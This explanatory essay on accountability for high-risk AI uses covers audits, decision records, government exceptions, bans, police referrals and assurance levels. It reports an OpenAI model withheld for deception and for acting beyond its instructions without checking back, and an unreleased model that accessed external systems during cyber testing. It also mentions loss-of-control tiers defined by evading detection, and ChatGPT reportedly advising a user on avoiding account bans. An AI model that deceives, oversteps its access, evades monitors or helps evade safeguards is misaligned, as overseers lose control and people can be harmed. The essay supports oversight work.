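# Accountability for high-risk uses of AI: independent audits, traceable government deployments and published abuse statistics

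## What would make an AI company's accountability claims checkable?

Accountability for high-risk uses of AI is the set of rules, records and outside checks that let people establish who must answer when an AI system does serious harm. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to general-purpose models and publish rules on what customers may not do with them. They also say they weigh dangerous uses before allowing them, hold government customers to agreed limits, and find and stop abuse. Most of the evidence for these claims is held by the companies and their customers. Outside assessors mostly work from public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies.

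A hypothetical case shows the difficulties an outsider faces. A border agency wants a language model to read visa applicants' travel histories and flag people for closer inspection. The developer's general rules forbid customers from rating individuals as security risks, so the agency asks for an exception. In March the developer grants it on two conditions: the agency may screen only applicants from abroad, and an officer must read the underlying file before acting on a flag. A year later, an engineer whose visa application the agency refused learns that the model had flagged her. She says that the flag was based on another person's travel record and that she lost a job because of the refusal.

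A reviewer who takes up her complaint has to reconstruct what happened. Someone at the agency wrote the request, and someone at the developer approved it, perhaps over a colleague's objection or after testing how often the model confuses people with similar names. On a particular day, a particular version of the model produced a flag, and an officer either opened the file or didn't. If the developer's own tests had shown frequent mix-ups, the fault may lie in the approval. If officers had begun refusing people on the flag alone, the agency broke the terms. The travel record in the agency's database may already have been wrong, in which case the model worked as expected. Or the officer may have refused her for a reason unrelated to the flag. No single organisation holds all the evidence needed to tell which explanation is right, and the agency and the developer, which hold most of it, each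 have a reason to prefer one explanation over another.

Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes "contractual exceptions" to the company's general rules for selected agencies. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* says the company may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if the contract terms and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". It gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example. The company's *Usage Policy* contains the same clause. Outsiders can learn from the clause that exceptions happen and who decides on them, but it sets no test of adequacy, so they could not show that a given exception failed one.

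### Developers, deployers, operators and high-risk uses

The developer is the company that makes the model. Brundage and colleagues also count as developers firms that significantly extend an existing model's abilities, for instance by training it further. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use, here the border agency. The operator is the person who works with it, here the visa officer. One organisation can be both developer and deployer, as when an AI company uses its own model internally.

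The EU's AI Act divides the roles differently. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, the closest term to "developer" is "provider", and "operator" covers every business along the supply chain, including importers and distributors. The visa officer would not be an operator in that sense.

A high-risk use is one in which error or abuse could seriously harm life, liberty, rights or security. Legal definitions are narrower. The EU applies its main duties to listed categories of "high-risk" system, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed those duties to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for the other. US federal agencies use the term "high-impact AI", from an April 2025 White House memorandum. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a note from the law firm Wiley, defines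 this as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions" with a legal or otherwise significant effect on matters such as a person's civil rights, privacy or access to employment. In a case like the engineer's, an agency can say that its officers decide and the model only advises. Whether this is true depends on what officers do with the flags, so the agency's own records may determine which rules apply.

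### The parts of a checkable claim

Accountants have long checked other people's claims, including non-financial ones. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists five elements of such work: three separate parties, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, enough good evidence and a written report. The detailed rules are in an international standard, ISAE 3000, which national bodies such as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants adopt (*ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, 2022). This section applies the five elements to AI companies and adds a sixth.

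To be checkable, a claim must be precise enough that evidence could show it to be false. A single counterexample would disprove "From March to August, an officer opened the underlying file before every refusal that followed a flag", but almost no finding would disprove "We hold government customers to agreed limits". Precision also lets a company choose the months or customers that make it look good. The assurance standard ISAE 3000 counts omissions as misstatements. When a client wants a report on only some of its programmes, the standard suggests that the practitioner consider whether the client has left out more significant ones with worse results.

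The checker then needs a criterion for judging the statement. Under ISAE 3000, a criterion must be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations, such as "adequate" safeguards, do not qualify. For the border agency, a usable criterion might be that the model attaches the wrong travel record to no more than one applicant in ten thousand, on a test that both sides have agreed on. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey of assessment methods from the Center for Democracy & Technology, recommends that evaluators define acceptable results before they run the test. It also describes how a check can stall when the method is in dispute. An outside monitor and the lending company Upstart were trying to establish whether a less discriminatory lending model of equal accuracy existed,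 and they reached an impasse over how to treat statistical uncertainty.

Evidence is harder to secure. The reviewer arrives a year late and depends on records made before anyone had complained. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a paper on record-keeping for algorithmic systems, points out that almost any record can help if it lets someone give an account to a body that can review it. But many AI teams keep poor records. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that people in the industry tend to regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, because the work moves fast and developers often juggle several projects. The memo that approved the exception may never have been written. If it was, the developer has had a year to change it to look better, so the reviewer needs evidence that the company cannot quietly alter, such as a log built to reveal later changes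 or a copy held by someone else. Even an unaltered record can leave things out, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. At the most demanding level of scrutiny, an auditor must confirm that the company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and decision process.

Someone competent, with access to the relevant evidence, then has to carry out an evaluation, a verification or an audit. Evaluation means testing or assessing a system or practice, for example by measuring how often the model mixes up travellers. Verification settles whether a specific claim is true, such as the claim that officers opened every file. An audit is broader than either. It is an independent examination against stated criteria that uses non-public evidence and ends in a reported conclusion. The weight of that conclusion depends on how deeply the auditor looked, which Brundage and colleagues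 grade in four assurance levels. People in the field often use these words interchangeably, as Bogen observes, and a company can benefit if readers mistake a narrow test for an audit.

Independence is a matter of degree too. Bogen says it depends largely on who chooses which systems are examined, who chooses the questions and who controls disclosure. The research organisation METR has tested models in partnership with leading AI companies, but has cautioned that such work should not be mistaken for meaningful oversight. ICAEW's *The five elements* requires three parties: the practitioner, the party responsible for the information and the intended users of the report. However, the last two can be a company's managers and its board, an arrangement that may serve the board well but does not help the engineer. ISAE 3000 is stricter about access. If a practitioner expects a client's limits on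 the work to prevent any conclusion, they must normally decline it as an assurance engagement.

An audit's result has to reach the people who rely on it. The results of internal audits rarely do, as Verma and colleagues note, which is partly why outsiders give these audits little credit. Publishing only the word "passed" is not much better, because readers need the scope, the criteria and the conclusion. With AI, they also need to know when the conclusion stops being valid. Brundage and colleagues warn that model updates and changes in use can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. An audit of the model version that the border agency used in March might be little help in judging the version that flagged the engineer.

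The accountants' list ends with the report. The sixth part, a consequence, has to come from elsewhere, because an assurance report can change a reader's confidence but does not oblige anyone to act. If the reviewer finds that officers never opened the files, some person or body must be able to reopen the refusals, suspend the exception, award compensation or impose a penalty.

### Transparency and accountability

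Consequences also separate accountability from transparency. Transparency means that an organisation releases information, while accountability means that someone must answer for what the information reveals. Much later work on algorithms borrows its definition of accountability from the political scientist Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Under that definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards by which the forum judges.

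Some scholars hold that accountability requires only reporting, justifying and debating, not consequences. Bovens disagrees, because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. That possibility is enough, and the forum need not impose the consequences by itself. Many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress for people, and audit offices expose waste that parliaments then press ministers to correct.

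Transparency and accountability can each exist without much of the other. If the developer publishes the border agency's exception in full, the engineer can read its two conditions, but nobody has to tell her whether the agency kept to them. Suppose instead that an inspector questions both organisations in private and has the power to suspend the exception. Both have then answered for their conduct, though the public has learned almost nothing. This second arrangement still requires some disclosure, because the inspector must see the files, and without some public notice the engineer might never have known she had anything to complain about.

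People harmed by an AI system are easy to overlook when accountability rests on a contract between the developer and a government agency, because either party could forgive the other's breach. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people who have been harmed, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum that holds the developer to account. On that view, an arrangement in which the developer answers only to its customer falls short even if both parties are satisfied with it.

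The *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, treats accountability as a chain. Documents, disclosures and access support independent evaluation, which feeds into consequences such as legal liability and regulation, so a company that releases more documents strengthens only the first part of the chain.

### Why audits, government records and abuse figures belong together

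An audit of the developer can show how it decided to grant the exception, including what it tested, who objected and whether it followed its own rules, but it may show very little about what happened at the visa desk. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that focus on companies that develop the most capable models and leave out those that only deploy them, though they acknowledge that high-risk settings also need their own assessments. To review what happened at the visa desk, the reviewer needs the government's records, which tie a flag to a model version, an officer and a decision.

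Those records cover one customer. They can't show whether the developer notices when customers in general break its rules, and its promise to police the border agency depends on that ability. Published abuse figures count the violations the company caught across all users, but no such figure could settle the engineer's complaint.

The three sources can also be checked against one another. The exceptions an auditor finds in the developer's files should match those in agencies' records, and the bans in a company's published statistics should correspond to archived decisions that an auditor can read. A company that distorts one account has to keep it consistent with documents that other people hold.

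### Access and its limits

All of this requires giving outsiders access to information that companies and governments keep confidential, often for good reason. The border agency's files contain private facts about thousands of applicants who never complained. The developer's model and training methods are valuable enough to attract thieves. A full account of how the company detects abuse would help abusers avoid detection, and the agency's screening rules would help smugglers just as much. NTIA called for more outside access, subject to protections for intellectual property, privacy and security.

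The argument for access is that public material leaves out much of what matters, and may come to leave out more. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, or supply versions with fewer safeguards to chosen customers, so tests of the public product will miss them. The border agency could have such a version. Developers may also publish less about risks because criminals and hostile states read what they publish. This is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but the secrecy makes a company's claims harder to check where an error would do the most harm.

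Companies in other industries already open confidential material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems, under controlled terms. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. They also suggest that the public could receive a redacted report, while the board, and in some cases a regulator, receives the full one. Readers of the redacted report would then have to trust the auditor instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the company does not control the auditor.

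AI developers often have considerable control over outside scrutiny of their systems. When they grant deeper access, they usually do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A developer with final say over redactions can remove a finding because it is embarrassing rather than dangerous, so someone else needs the power to challenge each redaction. Many complaints could be checked with little disclosure. For example, if an agency's system flagged an engineer's application over her travel history, an inspector with the right clearance could compare the flag with her real travel record and tell her whether the officer had opened her file, without revealing how the agency screens applicants or what it holds on anyone else.

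## Which decisions about high-risk uses need a reviewable record?

An inspector can check a company's decision only if there is a record of it. A decision record is a dated file showing who decided what about a use, on what evidence, under which rule and with what dissent. No company could write one for every decision. For example, Anthropic's products block some outputs automatically, and a log entry is enough for these blocks, which under Anthropic's Usage Policy do not by themselves indicate a violation. A full record is worth the effort when people have used their judgement and a mistake could seriously hurt someone. That covers decisions to release or withhold a model, to admit customers to restricted capabilities, to grant a government an exception, to ban an account and to report a user to the police.

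### Releasing or withholding a model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model did not quite meet its safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

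OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the closest thing to a published standard. Its main rule is that OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels. The framework has three tiers for "loss of control", the category closest to Jain's description. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. But OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Outsiders therefore can't tell how far Astra fell short of the standard, or whether that standard was this framework or a stricter internal one.

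Under an earlier OpenAI framework, the company's leadership made the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, made recommendations, but leadership could decide without it. A committee of the board could reverse leadership's decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined this framework as part of a study of twelve companies.

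When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it documents why, including foreseeable conditions that could invalidate the justification. It also publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. The framework does not require a similar explanation when OpenAI withholds a model. That decision needs a record too, because an unreleased model can still cause problems inside the company. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI tightened its controls, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began rewriting its safety rules. A useful record of the Astra decision would have to name the version of the rules that applied and the staff who may still use the model.

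### Admitting customers to restricted capabilities

A company can also release a model widely but restrict its most dangerous abilities to customers it has checked. Computer security is the main example, because defenders and attackers use the same skills to find flaws. Anthropic has limited access to its Mythos model, and OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber. Customers can also apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for access with adjusted safeguards, and a similar programme covers the life sciences.

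Anthropic decides which customers can join its cyber programme. Its rule on permitted work is fairly concrete. Customers may look for weaknesses in systems they own, in systems whose owner has authorised the work, or within an authorised "bug bounty", a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The test for admission is less clear from the Usage Policy, which refers only to "program-specific eligibility criteria". Even detailed criteria and a full list of members would not show what evidence a reviewer accepted or whom the company turned away. Wrongful refusals matter too, because they could leave a hospital's security team with weaker tools against well-equipped attackers.

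The harm from a wrongful admission grows with the model's abilities. A model in the highest of OpenAI's three cyber tiers can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

### Granting exceptions to government customers

Allowing the border agency to flag visa applicants would be a decision of this kind. Anthropic weighs five factors before it loosens its rules for an agency: whether Anthropic's models suit the proposed use, what legal powers the agency has, whether the agency is willing to keep talking to Anthropic, what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight there is. Even then, Anthropic keeps its bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations.

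These considerations don't set thresholds, so applying them takes judgement. A record could let reviewers check that judgement by naming, for instance, the court or parliamentary committee that Anthropic counted as oversight and stating what that body can do.

Outsiders can't easily tell which models the exceptions cover either. In December 2025 Anthropic limited them to models at "AI Safety Level 2", below the level at which its stronger protections begin. It has since rewritten the policy that defines those levels. The Usage Policy of November 2026 includes the exception clause but not the limit, so a reader of that policy alone can't tell whether more dangerous models qualify. Secrecy makes this even harder to determine for military contracts such as the Pentagon's.

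### Banning an account

Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use of the company's products and enforces its rules. Anthropic only has to suspect that a user broke the rules before it may warn them, slow or limit their access, or suspend or end it. Published totals of banned accounts can't show whether a particular ban was justified or effective.

OpenAI's handling of one ChatGPT user shows why the second point matters. Police say that on 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before dying by suicide. ChatGPT had reportedly given her tips on avoiding "another account ban", which suggests she had lost an account before, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026).

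A banned user may return under another name, so a ban can leave a company knowing less about someone who may be dangerous. After banning a user who has discussed violence, the company should record whether anyone looked for new accounts and whether anyone considered telling the police.

### Reporting a user to the police

OpenAI flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations about gun violence in June 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, but did not alert the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* reports that OpenAI said its reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to law enforcement.

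The plaintiffs suing OpenAI describe the decision differently and disagree over who made it. British Columbia, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. Other plaintiffs blame the global affairs team under political strategist Chris Lehane, according to Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. OpenAI denies their claims. In late September, a journalist who had revealed some of the conversations was still trying to get answers from the company, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*.

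A record from June 2025 could show who made the decision, whether anyone objected, and whether the reviewers assessed "credible" and "imminent" separately. OpenAI's threshold appears to require both, and a threat can be credible months before it is imminent. A record could not settle whether that threshold is right. A lower one would send the police to more people who were writing fiction or venting despair, so companies also need to keep records of the referrals they make.

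Some companies leave themselves less room for judgement than others. Anthropic's policy is that it "will report" to the authorities when it detects child sexual abuse material or a child who may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI weakened its commitment in 2025, from notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies in February to "we may notify" by August.

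### What a good record contains

The table below shows a completed record for an invented request. A small security firm wants a model with fewer cyber safeguards to test a water utility's control systems. The developer's rule, like Anthropic's, requires the system owner's authorisation.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Applicant and request | Security firm with twelve staff; wants reduced cyber safeguards for three months to test a water utility's control systems |
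| Identity checks | Reviewer found the firm in the company register, checked two users' passports and rang the utility on the number listed on its website |
| Evidence | Utility's signed authorisation, with a list of systems; references from two past clients. Missing: proof that the firm stores attack code securely |
| Rule applied | Cyber access rule, version 4: the system owner must authorise the work |
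| Decision | Head of cyber access approved the request on 3 March |
| Conditions | Two named users; work only on a test copy of the control system; developer logs every session; firm reports flaws to the utility within 48 hours |
| Dissent | One reviewer wanted to wait for proof of secure storage. The head of cyber access disagreed because the utility needed the results before a planned upgrade |
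| Expiry date | 3 June, or earlier if the utility withdraws its authorisation or the developer upgrades the model |
| Later review | On 17 June a colleague with no part in the approval read the logs, found one session on a system outside the list and blocked renewal until the firm explained it |

The evidence field also lists missing evidence, because a reviewer who sees only the supporting documents can't judge how much of a risk the approver took. The rule needs a version number because companies change their wording. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind first promised that it "will" update its safety case (its written argument that a model is safe) through further testing, then changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". A reviewer who judged an old decision by the new wording could excuse a failure to update the safety case, even though it broke the promise in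 force at the time.

Dissent is probably the field most likely to be missing from the record, since the person who overruled an objection often controls the file. The person who objected should write that entry and keep a copy. The developer should also record its refusals in the same form, so that a reviewer can check whether it treated similar applicants alike.

The form would suit the other decisions with a few changes. A release record would need the model version and its test results, and a record of a police referral would need the time each person saw the conversation.

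### What twelve companies have promised

Published safety frameworks offer some evidence of how willing AI companies are to bind themselves. Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores for consistency. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision in any of the frameworks on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could make up much of their shortfall by adopting provisions that others have already published.

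In the study, "we may consider" scored lower than "we will" wherever it appeared, though discretionary wording had no separate score. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing development, the most consequential step a company could promise. Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so the newer version no longer shows which body to ask about a decision.

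The twelve companies generally explain how they will decide whether to go ahead with a model more fully than they explain who could challenge that decision. Nine scored 50% or more on their decision procedures, but the companies did much worse on oversight. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, and all twelve scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Some oversight scores were higher, such as the 90% that OpenAI and Naver each received for oversight by a board committee.

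These scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly, while one that breaks its promises may score well. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the accompanying report that its framework had led readers to expect. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

Some of the documents have since changed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length. OpenAI now promises to publish and justify material changes to its document within 30 days, which would let outsiders see when it has weakened a rule.

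### Internal audit

Records are of little use if only the people who made the decisions read them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), describes one remedy, an internal audit function that checks a company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines. Such functions are standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. The head of the function, the chief audit executive, proposes a plan of work based on the company's largest risks, and the board approves it.

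Auditors could test whether the model behaves as the company claims, whether systems such as access controls and monitoring work, and whether the right people made decisions with the right information. Decision records help mainly with the last of these, where auditors also rely on interviews, other documents and walking through a process with the staff who run it. But a company can keep thorough records while its controls fail. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 when attackers exploited a known flaw that it had failed to patch. An auditor who read the security firm's record should therefore also check the logs to see whether the firm's access ended on 3 June.

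Gomez and colleagues treat an annual audit of high-risk areas as the baseline, with unscheduled six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident or sudden change. They expect auditors to need interviews and incident records as well as policies, because policies show only what staff are supposed to do.

An outside audit differs from an internal one mainly in giving customers, regulators or the public a conclusion they can use. The findings of an internal audit go to the company's own board, even if the company hires outsiders to do the audit, as the British bank Monzo did in 2018 before bringing most of the work in-house by 2024.

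Internal auditors know the company, can follow up on repairs over several years and can examine sensitive material on site. But outsiders tend to trust them less, and an auditor recruited from a safety team may have to check controls that they helped to design. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, with a cooling-off period for staff who move into audit.

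### Do records slow decisions and create legal exposure?

The objection about speed is strongest when decisions are numerous or urgent. A company can't write a long memo about every spam account it closes, and a threat to someone's life may leave only minutes to act. Gomez and colleagues add that leading developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, and that repeated interviews and document requests can take staff away from safety work. However, they rate governance reviews as the least disruptive kind of audit, and model tests, which can delay a release, as the most disruptive. These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement, but the reasoning is plausible.

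Much of the burden is also avoidable. OpenAI already writes a justification when it accepts a model's risks, so keeping it for later review would add little work. An automatic log could cover routine bans, and staff could write a full record only if the user appeals, a manager overrules a reviewer or someone's safety is at stake. In an emergency, staff could act first and write the record the next day.

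Legal exposure is harder to dismiss. In an American lawsuit the other side can usually demand relevant internal documents, and a note like the dissent in the table would help a plaintiff. California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues reply that this exposure reflects the accountability frameworks are meant to provide. That is a good argument from the public's point of view, but it won't persuade a company's lawyers.

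OpenAI faces several lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge even without a public record of its decision, and British Columbia has built part of its case on whistleblowers' accounts. A dated note from June 2025 would be strong evidence in the company's favour if its reviewers applied the threshold and found no imminent planning. If executives overruled the reviewers to protect the company's image, the note would be damaging, and a court ought to see it.

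Records could still make people less candid. Staff who expect a hostile lawyer to read their objections may write blandly or argue by phone instead. A company that voluntarily keeps honest files also takes a legal risk that a rival without files avoids. The legal objection therefore supports requiring every developer to keep them.

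## How does an independent audit of an AI company work?

Requiring AI developers to keep honest records helps outsiders only if someone independent reads them. Suppose a developer claims that every customer to whom it gave reduced cyber safeguards last year met its access rule. To test this, an auditor must establish what the claim covers, obtain the evidence and report a conclusion that the developer can't secretly change. Much of this procedure is still a proposal. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the kind of audit they envisioned did not yet exist, although METR has tried parts of the procedure at several leading companies.

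### From scope to follow-up

The auditor and the company start by agreeing on the scope in a contract. If the scope is narrow, readers may take a finding that is true of one part of the company as a verdict on the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, a developer's flagship product may behave better than its other models. In the cyber example, the scope should cover every route to reduced safeguards, including deals the sales team makes outside the official programme. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a New York City hiring-software law whose required audits appear to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

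The criteria for the access rule might be that the system's owner authorised the work, that the approver had the power to approve it and that access ended on the expiry date. Auditors can draw criteria from laws, technical standards, industry practice and the company's own promises, but there is not yet an agreed, detailed set for the most capable AI systems. An auditor who relies on the company's own rules may find that the company fully complies with a weak rule. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures.

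Auditors mainly need to talk to people, and a million documents are as useless to them as none, argues Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). Companies have reason to be cautious about granting access. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its servers, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

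Some audit evidence depends heavily on what the company tells the auditor. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic also supplied evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, including five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. An auditor of the access decisions could go further and ask the water utility whether it signed the authorisation in the file.

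As well as reading about the company's work, an auditor can test it by repeating a sample of the company's evaluations, checking that the model being tested is the one customers use, and attacking the safeguards to see whether they hold, which is known as red-teaming. With senior managers' agreement, the auditor could also apply for cyber access with a forged authorisation letter to see whether the reviewers notice the forgery.

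Auditors should explain their conclusion in enough detail that another auditor with the same access could repeat the main steps. The conclusion can be more nuanced than pass or fail. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for instance, METR agreed with the company about the level of risk but thought the company's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

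The company sees a draft before publication and can correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed and object to the conclusions. The final report should record its objections and the auditor's answers. The company's power to redact matters more than its chance to comment. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote each company a private report, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers of such a report know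 that something is missing, but they can't judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

A partial remedy is to let the auditor assess the redactions. In a March review of a different Anthropic report, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and considered whether it agreed with the company's public reasons for its redactions. If the public gets only a summary, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to attest that the summary is fair.

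The auditor follows up to check whether the company made the repairs it promised and whether the audit's conclusion still holds. The report should name the conditions its conclusion depends on, such as a particular version of the access rule, and should expire when they change. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, examining releases and incidents as they occur, and using automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour.

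### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each report state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors at higher levels take less on trust. The paper gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
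| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Auditors largely believe the company. They can find glaring gaps but not deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Deeper technical access to the main systems; full safety cases, decision records and incident history; interviews across departments | Auditors gather most evidence directly. They can catch carelessness and cherry-picked tests, but assume that the company is not actively deceiving them |
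| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their inner workings; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Auditors can catch most concealment, but not very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several separately chosen teams; unannounced inspections; checks on the computing hardware | Auditors assume that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. Only new or unknown methods of evasion should escape them |

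To check the claim about cyber access, an AAL-1 auditor would read the access policy, interview whoever runs the programme and mostly accept the answers. An AAL-2 auditor would check decision files to see whether the company followed the policy. An AAL-3 auditor would review major decisions as the company made them, and an AAL-4 auditor would allow for the possibility that the company might be keeping a second, secret set of approvals.

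Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every developer of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Their reasons are largely practical, since a small team can do the work with existing methods and outsiders learn more from the result than from a company's self-assessment. Some other professions would not call it an audit. The paper counts METR's 2025 review at Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits, but in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim to have audited anything.

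The near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier is AAL-2. These companies build the newest and least understood systems, so a mistaken audit could do more harm and a more expensive audit is easier to justify. AAL-2 also looked achievable by mid-2026. The two higher levels require tools that are not ready, such as a reliable way to account for all the computing a company uses. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon.

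AAL-2 is a sensible target for claims about high-risk uses, because at that level auditors read decision records and interview staff about what happens in practice. But the audit still depends on the company being honest. A clean report would be good evidence that the staff who approve access are not careless, but much weaker evidence that executives have no undisclosed arrangement with a favoured customer.

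### Embedded assessments

A visiting auditor may see only what the company has prepared for the visit. An embedded assessment gives outsiders access similar to an employee's to the company's systems, staff and documents, usually from a desk in its offices. METR piloted this kind of assessment at Anthropic in March 2026, with one evaluator for three weeks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic let in six METR evaluators in October and that they can publish their findings without a company veto.

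Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, set out seven choices that a company and its evaluators need to make.

| Choice | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Any internal system or practice | At least the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended |
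| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work; the company must give reasons for any refusal |
| How long to stay | Fixed period, flexible period, continuous | Continuous |
| When to assess | At the company's invitation, on a schedule, after set events, unannounced | Continuous, with targeted investigations after serious incidents; where this isn't yet feasible, scheduled reviews plus extra ones after set events |
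| Terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four in advance; evaluators control their reports, and their pay does not depend on their findings |
| What to publish | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions; the company publishes its response |
| Where to take serious concerns | No set route, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body; a route to government as a further step |

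The argument for having evaluators stay continuously is that companies change their models, tools and permissions too often for occasional visitors to keep up. If evaluators come only by invitation, a company can also invite them when it expects good results. Visits of a fixed length are easier to plan but may be too short. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating an incident in the summer of 2026 but spent six. Unannounced visits, which are common in food and nuclear inspection, would give a better picture of ordinary conditions, but they are hard to arrange when visitors need vetting, laptops and supervision.

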